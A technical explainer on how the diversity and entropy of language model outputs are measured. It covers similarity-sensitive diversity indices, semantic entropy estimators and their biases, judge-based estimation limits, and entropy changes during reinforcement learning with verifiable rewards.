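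This formula doesn't use eigenvalues, so it works for the dates. In the earlier example, four answers give one full date, four give the other, and two give only the year. The ordinariness is 0.6 for each full date and 1 for the year, so the entropy is 0.59 bits regardless of the order of the answers, whereas clustering gave zero or 0.97 bits depending on the order.

Two equally common species with similarity z have a diversity of 2/(1 + z). At z = 0.9 this is 1.05, while the Vendi Score is 1.22, so the same similarity affects the two measures differently. *Entropy and Diversity* solves the equation for z to help researchers choose similarities. A researcher who thinks that an equal mixture of two species should count as d species must set z = 2/d − 1. The book adds that using ordinary effective numbers is also a choice of similarities, because they assume that different species have nothing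 in common.

### Kernel language entropy

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used degrees of similarity to detect wrong answers. They object that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house".

Their method samples ten answers and runs an entailment model on every pair in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the two scores add up to the strength of the link between the answers. A *heat kernel* then turns the links into similarities:

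K = e^(−tL)

L is a matrix with the total strength of each answer's links on the diagonal and the negative of each link's strength elsewhere. K describes how far heat placed on one answer would spread to the others in time t. The last steps are to rescale K so that every diagonal entry is 1/n, then compute the entropy of its eigenvalues. Kernel language entropy is therefore the logarithm of the Vendi Score for the same similarities.

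Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any set of clusters, there is a block-diagonal kernel whose entropy equals semantic entropy. The heat kernel did better than semantic entropy in most of their comparisons across twelve models and five question sets. With Llama 2 70B Chat, using the heat kernel instead of semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical ones. With Falcon 40B on questions from Google searches, it lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

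### The width of the similarity function sets the resolution

These measures have no cut-off between "same" and "different", but most similarity functions have a *width*, which also controls how close two items must be to count as similar. Leinster and Meckes mention the rule Z = e^(−d), where d is the distance between two items. Dividing d by a width w gives e^(−d/w). Only near-identical items count as similar when w is small, while almost all items do when w is large.

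Suppose people ask two models about closing the main street. Model A gives four different reasons, all in favour, each at distance 1 from the others. Model B gives two replies equally often, one for and one against, at distance 10 from each other. The table shows how the width changes the comparison.

| Width | Vendi Score, A | Vendi Score, B | Leinster-Cobbold, A | Leinster-Cobbold, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
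| 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.79 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.36 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 1.76 |
| 50 | 1.10 | 1.36 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

At the smallest width, both measures count reasons and rank A first. At a width of 5, they come closer to counting stances and rank B above A, even though the outputs and the distances are the same. Choosing a width is therefore much the same decision as choosing between grouping by meaning and grouping by stance, but it is less visible.

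At a width of 1, the two formulas disagree even though they use the same similarities. Friedman and Dieng found such a disagreement in samples of 2,500 molecules. By average dissimilarity, a hidden Markov model (a simple statistical generator) scored 0.871, above the 0.855 of real molecules. Its Vendi Score was 251, the lowest of all the generators, against 404 for the real molecules. Most of its molecules were unlike each other, but the sample contained clusters of duplicates, which have little effect on an average over all pairs.

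In kernel language entropy, the time t has the same role as the width. If ten answers are all neutral to one another, every link has strength 1, and the effective number is 9.3 at t = 0.1, 3.7 at t = 0.3 and 1.0 at t = 1. If the entailment model made no mistakes, the effective number for the answers about Paris and Madrid would be 2.4 at t = 0.3 and would approach the grouped value of 1.65 only as t increased.

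Nikitin and colleagues chose t by adding links to an artificial graph and rejecting values at which the entropy dropped to zero too quickly. This avoids useless settings but does not identify which differences in meaning matter. They report that default values worked about as well for detecting errors as values tuned on separate questions. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) uses their default of 0.3 for a graph built from embeddings, although the same t may not give the same resolution when the links have different strengths.

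The entropy also depends on the number of samples. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), which compares candidate tokens instead of whole answers, considers δ tokens that never contradict one another. Before rescaling, the kernel's eigenvalues are 1 and δ − 1 copies of e^(−tδ), so at a fixed t the entropy falls towards zero once there are enough tokens. By the same arithmetic, at t = 0.3 two answers that entail each other have an effective number of 1.72, and ten such answers have 1.17. The correct number of meanings is 1 in both cases, because all the answers mean the same thing.

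Changing what the similarity function compares can also reverse a ranking. Friedman and Dieng scored the diversity of bedroom images from two generators, StyleGAN and ADM, using two similarity functions. One compared embeddings from an image classifier, and the other compared raw pixels. StyleGAN scored 8.76 with embeddings and 3.09 with pixels, while ADM scored 7.97 and 3.27. StyleGAN's images were therefore more diverse in content, as the classifier represents it, while ADM's were more diverse in light and colour.

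Removing the threshold does not correct a poor similarity function. With the sentence encoder that Hoche and colleagues tested, contradictory answers have an average similarity of 0.91. Two answers with that similarity have a Vendi Score of 1.20, when the score should be 2. With the entailment model, a correct sentence and the matching bare answer have an average similarity of 0.27, which gives a score of 1.93 when it should be 1.

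### The order of the entropy

Even when everyone agrees on the outcomes and their similarities, researchers can disagree about how much rare outcomes should count. *Hill numbers* make this choice explicit with a parameter q, called the order:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The *Rényi entropy* of order q is the logarithm of D_q. The formula for D_q would divide by zero at q = 1, but its limit there is the exponential of Shannon entropy. The table compares a model that gives four answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 with one that gives three answers equally often.

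| Order | Hill number | Four uneven answers | Three even answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of outcomes | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | exponential of Shannon entropy | 2.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 / probability that two random draws match | 1.92 | 3 |
| ∞ | 1 / probability of the commonest outcome | 1.43 | 3 |

Order 0 gives the rarest answer the same weight as the most common, and infinite order depends only on the most common answer. No single order is correct. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups language models' claims by meaning and then uses order 1 to balance rare and frequent claims. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) plots diversity at a range of orders for the landmarks that image models depict. DALL·E 2 ranked third at order 0 and first above roughly order 1.

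A measure can require a choice of order that is separate from the choice of grouping or similarities. Leinster-Cobbold diversity of order q replaces pᵢ^q in the formula with pᵢ(Zp)ᵢ^(q−1). *Entropy and Diversity* gives counts of butterflies in the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador, and sets the similarity of two species to 0.5 if they belong to the same genus. The effective numbers below follow from those counts.

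| Similarity within a genus | Order | Canopy | Understorey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.67 | 3.79 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.68 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.05 | 3.04 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.43 | 2.84 |

If the measure treats all species as unrelated, the canopy is more diverse than the understorey at both orders. Accounting for similarity lowers the canopy's diversity more than the understorey's, because most canopy butterflies belong to three species of one genus. The two habitats are then almost equally diverse at order 1, and the understorey is more diverse at order 2.

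*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to other orders by applying the Hill formula to the eigenvalues. It recommends infinite order for finding duplicates and orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because these low orders are sensitive to rare items. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports both orders 1 and 2.

### Language models trained on their own output

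*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) shows how much the order can matter for text. Srivastava repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations, varying the temperature used to generate the training text. All the models then generated text under the same sampling settings. The outcomes are individual words, counted across all of a model's text, so the entropies describe vocabulary, not whole strings or meanings.

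The table gives the change in entropy from the original model to the ninth generation, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the estimated training temperature at which the change turns from a loss into a gain.

| Order | Change at T = 0.9 (bits) | Change at T = 1 (bits) | Change at T = 1.1 (bits) | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.91 | −0.81 | +0.88 | 1.035 |
| 1 | −2.26 | +0.08 | +3.14 | 0.997 |
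| 2 | −0.89 | +0.94 | +4.87 | 0.962 |
| ∞ | −0.23 | +0.93 | +4.16 | 0.927 |

Measured diversity fell at every order when T = 0.9 and rose at every order when T = 1.1. At T = 1, whether it fell or rose depended on the order. In the first 13,000 words of each text, the ninth generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the original model, but its order-2 entropy was 0.91 bits higher, so its effective number of words was about 88% higher.

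The model had lost rare words and also used its most common words less. In the longer texts behind the table, the share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%. The original model's ten most common words, all function words, account for slightly more than 100% of the fall in the probability that two randomly chosen words match. When Srivastava excluded the 50 most common words, entropy fell at all four orders.

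In four other settings, including a larger English model and a German one, the measure of infinite order again turned before the measure of order 0. The Hindi result is fragile because it depends on interpolating between the tested temperatures. None of the retrained models had more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

Changing the unit of counting also changed the results. Counting three-word phrases reversed the sequence of turning points, and at T = 1 the infinite-order entropy fell by 0.83 bits instead of rising. With a Chinese model, order-2 entropy fell at every temperature when Srivastava counted characters, but rose by 3.61 bits at T = 1.1 when the units were the model's own tokens. Both calculations used order 2, so only the choice of outcomes can explain the difference.

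A drop in the number of distinct words and in the share of the most common word does not by itself show that a model is damaged. At T = 1, the ninth generation showed both changes and was much worse at predicting a human-written novel, with a *perplexity* (the exponential of the average −ln p per token) 3.8 times the original value. Fine-tuning on human text produced the same two changes, but perplexity on the novel fell to 0.6 times its starting value.

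The loss of vocabulary at T = 1 also appeared only in long samples. In the first 1,000 words, the ninth generation used more distinct words than the original model in all five runs. The ninth generation used fewer in all five runs only when the samples reached 8,000 words.

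## Estimating entropy from a limited number of samples

Researchers usually estimate the entropy of a model's replies from a small sample, often ten or sixteen per prompt. The simplest method is the *frequency estimate*, which treats each class's share of the sample as its probability and applies Shannon's formula. Its accuracy depends on the grouping. Sixteen replies may be enough to estimate how a model's replies split between two stances, but they will not include some of the rarer meanings or nearly all of the possible strings.

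### Why frequencies fail for strings

If sixteen sampled strings all differ, each has a share of 1/16, and the frequency estimate of entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the highest value sixteen samples can give. Two models with string entropies of 200 and 300 nats (about 289 and 433 bits) would then both score 4 bits.

Sixteen different strings rule out a very narrow distribution. A model that chose evenly among 45 strings would produce sixteen different ones only about 5% of the time. With 1,000 equally likely strings this would happen 89% of the time, and with 10⁴³ practically always, so the sample cannot distinguish 1,000 strings from 10⁴³.

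A saturated estimate of string entropy also makes estimates of within-meaning entropy unreliable, because the chain rule gives within-meaning entropy as string entropy minus meaning entropy. If the string estimate is 4 bits both before and after training, any fall in measured meaning entropy will look like an equal rise in variety of wording, regardless of how the wording actually changed.

Using the model's own probabilities avoids the problem. Entropy is the average of −log p, so a researcher can estimate it by averaging −log p over the sampled strings, with p taken from the model. This estimate is correct on average even if no string occurs twice, but it is still noisy. If −log p varies between strings with a standard deviation of 40 nats, the average of sixteen has a standard error of 10 nats. Summing the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, instead of −log p for each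 drawn token, gives the same result on average and is usually less noisy.

A language model computes the probability of a string but not of a meaning, which would require summing over every possible wording. But there are far fewer meanings than strings, so meanings recur within a sample, and their frequencies help estimate their probabilities.

### How far the frequency estimate falls short

Write p for the true probability of a class and f for its share of a sample of N replies. The frequency estimate is −Σ f ln f. A researcher who somehow knew the true probabilities could calculate −Σ f ln p instead, which equals the true entropy on average because f equals p on average. The second quantity minus the first is a relative entropy:

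Σ f ln (f/p) = D(f‖p)

Relative entropy is never negative, so the frequency estimate is too low on average. When f is close to p, D is approximately the sum of (f − p)²/(2p) over the classes. The average of (f − p)² is p(1 − p)/N, so each class contributes (1 − p)/(2N). Adding up K classes gives the leading term of the bias:

average shortfall ≈ (K − 1)/(2N) nats

With nine meanings and sixteen samples, the shortfall is approximately 8/32 = 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits. This approximation is rough when each meaning appears only once or twice. The exact shortfall for nine equally likely meanings is 0.29 nats.

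The bias can make two models appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference between them. The table lists three hypothetical models and, for each, the exact average of the frequency estimate from sixteen samples.

| Model | Probabilities of the meanings | Number of meanings | True entropy (bits) | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight at 1/8 | 8 | 3 | 2.63 |
| B | one at 1/2, sixteen at 1/32 | 17 | 3 | 2.26 |
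| C | two at 1/4, four at 1/8 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.24 |

Models A and B have the same entropy, but the estimate for B is 0.37 bits lower because B has more meanings that the samples can miss. The entropies of B and C differ by half a bit, but their estimates are almost the same. If training turned B into C by removing its rare meanings, a researcher with sixteen samples per prompt would probably report no change.

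Averaging over many prompts removes the random error, which for a single prompt can be larger than the bias, but leaves the bias unchanged. Taking more samples per prompt reduces the bias, and with nine meanings, 400 samples bring the shortfall down to 0.01 nats. A coarser grouping also reduces it, since two stances and sixteen samples give a shortfall of only about 0.03 nats, but the entropy then measures diversity of stance rather than diversity of meaning.

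### Is the 2023 estimator unbiased?

Kuhn and colleagues' formula for semantic entropy gives every distinct cluster equal weight, so it is biased, although they describe it as unbiased. It would be unbiased if it averaged −log p over all the sampled answers, so that a cluster with nine answers counted nine times.

In the earlier example, Paris has probability 0.9 and London 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.47 bits. We assume the researcher knows both probabilities exactly. With one or two samples, the formula is correct on average, because averaging over clusters then gives the same result as averaging over samples. Its average rises to 0.58 bits with three samples, 1.18 with ten and 1.74 with a hundred. More samples make the estimate worse because London is more likely to turn up, and when it does, it gets half the weight. The claim is therefore wrong in general, although it holds when all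 the clusters are equally likely.

In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) made the same objection after inspecting the code. The formula wrongly assumes that the clusters in the average are draws from the distribution over meanings. The paper replaces the formula with a sum that weights each cluster's −log p by the cluster's probability.

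The 2024 version by Farquhar and colleagues first rescales the probabilities of the observed clusters to add up to 1, then weights the clusters in the same way. A meaning that never appears in the sample still contributes nothing, and the rescaling gives its probability to the meanings that did appear. The entropy estimate therefore tends to be too low, like the frequency estimate.

### Weighting by probability or counting

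Farquhar and colleagues state that their discrete version, which uses frequencies, converges to the probability-weighted one as the sample grows. This no longer holds when the probabilities are normalised by length. Suppose a model answers "Paris", a single token, with probability 0.9, and a particular five-token sentence naming Madrid with probability 0.1. Length normalisation raises the sentence's probability to 0.63. The weighted entropy then approaches 0.98 bits if the sum counts each distinct answer once, or 0.37 bits if it counts every repeat. The discrete version converges to the correct value, 0.47 bits.

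Model probabilities without length normalisation can help when strings repeat. Aichberger and colleagues simulated four outcomes with probabilities 0.15, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45, the first two in one cluster and the last two in another. With few samples, adding up the probabilities of the observed outcomes gave a more biased estimate of the cluster probabilities than counting did, but its variance fell much faster. Once all four outcomes have appeared, the sum is exact, while the frequencies still fluctuate. Long replies rarely repeat, so this advantage mostly applies to short answers.

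In practice, weighting answers by their probability gives nearly the same cluster probabilities as counting them. McCabe and colleagues compared the two methods on the same answers and found a relative entropy nearly always well below 0.01. Length normalisation could explain this, because it makes the weights similar, and adding up similar weights is close to counting answers. In one example from Aichberger and colleagues, five sampled answers about the date of the Declaration of Independence had normalised probabilities between 0.54 and 0.79. McCabe and colleagues did find the weighted version less sensitive to samples in which a very rare meaning happened to appear.

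Another option is to change how answers are sampled. Aichberger and colleagues take one answer, find a word its meaning depends on, replace it with a likely alternative and let the model finish the sentence. Five ordinary samples about the Declaration all gave 4 July 1776, while five samples steered this way gave five different dates. Each steered answer then needs a weight equal to its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the steering. Without these weights, the method would greatly exaggerate diversity. The formula for the weights also relies on what Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption about which word the method replaces.

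### Estimating how many meanings exist

Based on the bias formula, one could correct the estimate by adding (K − 1)/(2N), but K is unknown, and the number of meanings in the sample is only a lower limit on K. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught.

McCabe and colleagues use the ecologists' solution, which relies on *singletons*, the classes that appear exactly once. If there are many singletons, many other classes have probably not appeared. The *Good-Turing* method estimates that the observed classes cover a share 1 − f₁/n of the total probability, where f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of samples. Dividing the number of observed classes by this share gives an estimate of the total number of classes.

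Suppose ten answers to "Name a French river" include the Seine four times, the Loire twice and four other rivers once each. The sample has six meanings, four of them singletons, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 and the estimated number of meanings is 6/0.6 = 10. Chao and Shen's entropy estimator, from ecology, multiplies each frequency by the coverage and gives more weight to meanings that a sample this small could easily have missed. It raises the estimated entropy from 2.32 bits to 3.15, and the effective number of meanings from 5 to about 9.

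The Good-Turing estimate of the number of classes is undefined if all the answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. Sampled strings usually do all differ, so the estimate usually cannot be used to correct string frequencies. For meanings, McCabe and colleagues use the larger of the Good-Turing estimate and a second estimate, calculated from the entailment probabilities between answers. If no two answers share a meaning, they use only the second.

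They tested the estimators on five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The true entropy was unknown, so they used the probability-weighted semantic entropy of 100 answers as a reference. On average, both standard versions fell below this reference at the usual sample sizes. The table gives the mean squared error with ten answers for three of the twenty combinations of model and question set. The combined estimate had the smallest error in all twenty.

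| Model and questions | Frequency estimate | Good-Turing correction | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, questions with a supporting text | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1, open questions with several correct answers | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Mistral, biomedical questions | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The reference is itself an estimate that ignores unseen meanings, so the true shortfall is probably larger than measured. The correction can also overshoot. For three questions, Gemma 3 nearly always gave the same answer, but a rare alternative appeared within the first ten samples, so the combined estimate was about ten times the reference.

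McCabe and colleagues also assume the clusters are correct, but clustering mistakes can raise the entropy. On questions where a human annotator judged all the answers equivalent, their entailment model separated about 11% of the pairs. Wrongly placing one of ten equivalent answers in its own cluster raises the entropy from zero to 0.47 bits. This error and the sampling bias may partly cancel, but the amount of cancellation would change with the number of samples or the length of the answers.

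### Using many verdicts from an unreliable judge

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proposes *semantic spectral entropy*, which uses a language model to compare every pair of answers instead of comparing each new answer with one member of each cluster. With enough samples, these comparisons can compensate for that model's mistakes.

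Suppose 100 answers divide evenly between two meanings, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on one pair in five. The judge will match each answer with about 39 of the 49 others that share its meaning and about 10 of the 50 that don't, so the two groups are still clear from the verdicts over all pairs. *Spectral clustering* finds such groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the verdicts. The entropy is then estimated as usual, from the fraction of answers in each group.

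Liu proves that the error due to misplaced answers shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. The proof assumes that the judge matches all pairs with the same meaning at one fixed rate and all other pairs at another, that no cluster is too small, and that the researcher knows the number of clusters. In practice the researcher would have to estimate this number, and Liu suggests doing so by cross-validation. The guarantee is for large samples, so with sixteen answers the bias of the frequency estimate remains. Increasing the sample to a hundred answers would require 4,950 pairwise comparisons.

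### How weak can a judge be?

Even a judge too weak to reveal the meaning of any single answer can provide enough information to estimate the entropy. Suppose it declares two answers equivalent with probability q if their meanings differ and q + Δ if they are the same. The expected share of "equivalent" verdicts is then

q + Δ × Σ p²

where Σ p² is the probability that two random answers share a meaning. If q is 0.3, Δ is 0.2 and the judge matches 42% of pairs, Σ p² must be 0.6. With only two possible meanings, their probabilities must be about 0.72 and 0.28, and the entropy is 0.85 bits. The calculation never assigns an answer to a cluster.

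With more meanings, the researcher needs not only Σ p² but also Σ p³ and so on up to Σ pᴷ. To estimate Σ p³, the researcher subtracts q from each verdict, divides by Δ, and multiplies the result for answers 1 and 2 by the result for answers 2 and 3. Every extra verdict adds noise, so Σ pᴷ is the hardest to estimate.

In *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, Yu and Liu (2026) calculate the best accuracy any method can guarantee in this setting. They assume that q and Δ are known, that at most K meanings exist, and that the judge's errors on different pairs are independent once the meanings are fixed. If Δ shrinks as n^(−γ) while the sample grows, reliable estimation is possible exactly when γ is below K/(2K − 2). This limit is 3/4 for three meanings and 5/8 for five, so more possible meanings require a better judge.

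Below the limit, accuracy depends on how many meanings can be rare. With three meanings, the squared error shrinks like 1/N, where N = n³Δ⁴, if none can be rare, but only like 1/√N if two can be. Observing the meanings directly would make the squared error shrink like 1/n.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, drop the assumption that the judge recognises every meaning equally well. For example, a judge may recognise paraphrases more easily when the answers are short. They keep the other assumptions, including a single known rate of false matches, and assume the researcher knows how well the judge recognises each meaning. Even so, for almost every pattern of reliability, the limit on γ for three meanings falls from 3/4 to 5/8, which is the limit for a uniform judge on five meanings.

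The limit falls even if the uneven judge recognises every meaning at least as well as the uniform judge does. Suppose the uneven judge's advantage over chance matches is Δ for the first meaning, 2Δ for the second and 4Δ for the third. Few matches could mean that the answers are varied, or that most of them have the first meaning, which the judge recognises worst. A researcher who knows the three rates still can't distinguish these cases without knowing which answers have which meaning.

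Yu and Liu illustrate the problem with two distributions over three meanings. One has probabilities of about 0.51, 0.45 and 0.04 and an entropy of 1.21 bits. The other has probabilities of about 0.63, 0.13 and 0.24 and an entropy of 1.29 bits. The averages of multiplied verdicts described above are identical for both distributions when the sets contain two, three or four answers. Only sets of five or more separate the distributions, and those averages are much noisier. In the hardest cases all the meanings are common, whereas for a uniform judge the hardest cases involve rare ones.

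*Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) considers judges whose error rates depend on which two meanings they compare. For example, a judge may confuse two similar dates more often than two cities. With three meanings and known error rates, estimating entropy is harder in the general case than with a judge whose error rates are the same for every pair, but easier than when only the judge's ability to recognise matches varies.

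These limits describe how accuracy changes as the sample becomes very large and the judge becomes very weak. With 10,000 answers, n^(−3/4) is 0.001 and n^(−5/8) is about 0.003, so the judge's verdicts would be almost random. Entailment models are far better than that on short factual answers, and the theorems do not give a numerical error for ten samples. The theorems are relevant in practice to how researchers check judges. A researcher would need hand-labelled pairs for each kind of answer to find out whether the judge recognises some meanings better than others, because a single accuracy figure averaged over all pairs does not show this.

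## Token, strategy and answer entropy during reinforcement learning

Token-level entropy often falls sharply during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and many researchers interpret the fall as a loss of exploration. But entropy measured at coarser levels does not always move in the same direction. In two published models, token-level entropy rose during training while the entropy of the final answers fell steeply. In several others, token-level entropy fell or stayed flat while the phrases that direct the reasoning became more varied.

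### Entropy collapse

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, without the extra terms that developers often add to keep entropy up. Token-level entropy dropped almost to zero, while accuracy on separate test problems rose quickly and then levelled off. In runs of 2,400 training steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

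A formula with two constants fitted the results closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the accuracy, H is the token-level entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of tokens per position, accuracy rises linearly as this number falls. If a were 20 percentage points and b were 60, a model would score 20% at an effective number of 2, 30% at 1.5 and 40% at 1. The last score would be its maximum, because an effective number cannot be less than 1.

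Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for models in the Qwen2.5 family and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve. Cui and colleagues concluded that models gain reward by losing entropy and stop improving when no entropy is left.

The close fit does not prove that low entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve would connect them even if something else slowed both, such as a shortage of problems the model could still learn from. Cui and colleagues also say the relation may not be universal, because other researchers saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or training responses from another source.

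Researchers linked entropy to exploration partly by looking at the responses. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Entropy fell quickly, and the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. If every response in a group earns the same reward, none is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

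*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques, describes a feedback loop. As entropy falls, the model samples fewer alternatives, so training mostly reinforces patterns that were already likely, and entropy falls further.

Nearly identical responses are direct evidence of lost variety, but a low average token-level entropy is much weaker evidence. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 5,000 tokens has a string entropy of 50 nats, or an effective number of about 5 × 10²¹ strings. The average does not show whether those strings take different approaches or only use different words.

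Jin and colleagues found that models with more severe entropy collapse were also more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence less accurately reflected how likely they were to be right.

### Why training lowers token-level entropy

In the customer-support example, rewarding a likely token lowered the entropy and rewarding an unlikely one raised it. Cui and colleagues derive the general rule for small updates, under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the score of each token independently:

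change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × A)

Here η is the learning rate, p is a token's probability and A is its advantage. Cov is the covariance over the tokens the model might sample. When likely tokens tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and only the likely one leads to a correct answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. The covariance is 0.071, and entropy falls by about 0.071η nats. If only the unlikely token leads to a correct answer, the advantages are −0.2 and +0.8, and entropy rises by the same amount.

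Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single choice. It stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. The covariance was highest for easy prompts, which the model usually answered correctly.

These results suggest that much of the lost entropy comes from the model assigning more probability to responses that were already likely and usually right. In that case, training reduces useful exploration only if it makes better alternatives rarer. Token-level entropy is not enough to tell whether this happened, because it does not depend on how good the alternatives were.

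### Looser limits on unlikely tokens

DAPO changes GRPO's *clipping* rule, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Normally, a rewarded token gets no further push once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before the push stops. The rule does not restrain a token with probability 0.9, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

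The *Clip-Higher* technique in DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability, so an unlikely token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.0128. Yu, Zhang and colleagues left the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. With the new upper limit, entropy no longer collapsed and the samples became more varied. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a recipe for longer training, adopts the same change and reports that it helped retain entropy.

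Clip-Higher contributed only 2 of the 20 percentage points that DAPO gained over plain GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Ignoring responses that were cut off for length raised the score to 36%, and adding Clip-Higher raised it to 38%. Two further changes brought it to 42%. The last change, which replaced prompts that the model always or never solved, raised it to 50%. Each technique's contribution might differ if the techniques were added in another order.

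Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens with the highest covariance. Their *Clip-Cov* method leaves a few of these tokens, chosen at random, out of each update. *KL-Cov* penalises changes to the model's predictions at such tokens, measured by relative entropy (KL divergence). The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, gives average scores for Qwen2.5-32B of 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with Clip-Higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov.

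Methods that preserve token-level entropy can improve accuracy. But they also change which tokens the model learns from, so the gains could come from better updates rather than from the higher entropy.

### Token-level entropy can rise while answer entropy falls

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured token-level entropy and answer entropy on the same responses. They compared five RLVR-trained models with the models they were trained from. For every question in five mathematics benchmarks, they sampled 32 responses at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

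Token-level entropy was averaged over the positions in each response and then over the 32 responses. Answer entropy was the Shannon entropy of the final answers, calculated from the share of responses that gave each answer. Different wrong answers counted as separate outcomes, and all incomplete responses shared the label "NA". Both measures were averaged over the questions in each benchmark and then over the five benchmarks.

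The table gives the averages before and after training. The final column is the average length times the token-level entropy, a rough estimate of the string entropy.

| Trained model | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) | Token-level entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Length × token-level entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 10,422 → 6,479 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 4,590 → 3,370 |
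| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 7,745 → 6,995 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 2,870 → 1,610 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 7,745 → 10,096 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 2,870 → 1,620 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 6,755 → 8,697 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 2,230 → 1,220 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 1,426 → 4,989 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 260 → 1,450 |

Accuracy rose and answer entropy fell for every trained model on every benchmark. Token-level entropy rose on all five benchmarks for ProRL and DAPO-32B and fell on all five for the other models. For ProRL, the effective number of tokens per position rose from about 1.55 to 1.68, while the effective number of answers fell from about 3.7 to 1.9.

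ProRL and DAPO-32B were both trained with looser clipping limits to prevent entropy collapse. Token-level entropy did not collapse, but the answers became less varied, which is usually what a user wants on problems with one correct answer. The results also show that accuracy can improve a great deal without a fall in token-level entropy. This does not contradict the formula of Cui and colleagues, which applies to training without such interventions.

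ProRL's responses became so much shorter that their estimated string entropy fell by about 27%, even though each token became less predictable. DAPO-32B's responses became more than three times as long, and the estimate rose more than fivefold. Measured by string entropy, training therefore reduced diversity in ProRL and increased it in DAPO-32B, whereas token-level entropy rose in both and answer entropy fell in both.

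Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same model, but Skywork-OR1-7B has lower token-level entropy (0.16 nats against 0.23) and higher answer entropy (0.54 nats against 0.50). The same pattern appears on all five benchmarks. However, the gap in answer entropy is small, and on two benchmarks it is only 0.01 nats, which could easily be sampling error. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the changes in ProRL and DAPO-32B.

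### Why answer entropy fell

Answer entropy can rise as a model becomes more accurate. Wu and colleagues give an example with two possible responses, one correct and one incorrect. If training raises the probability of the correct response from 0.1 to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. A further increase to 0.9 would bring the entropy back down to 0.325 nats. Training can thus raise answer entropy on a hard question and lower it on an easier one.

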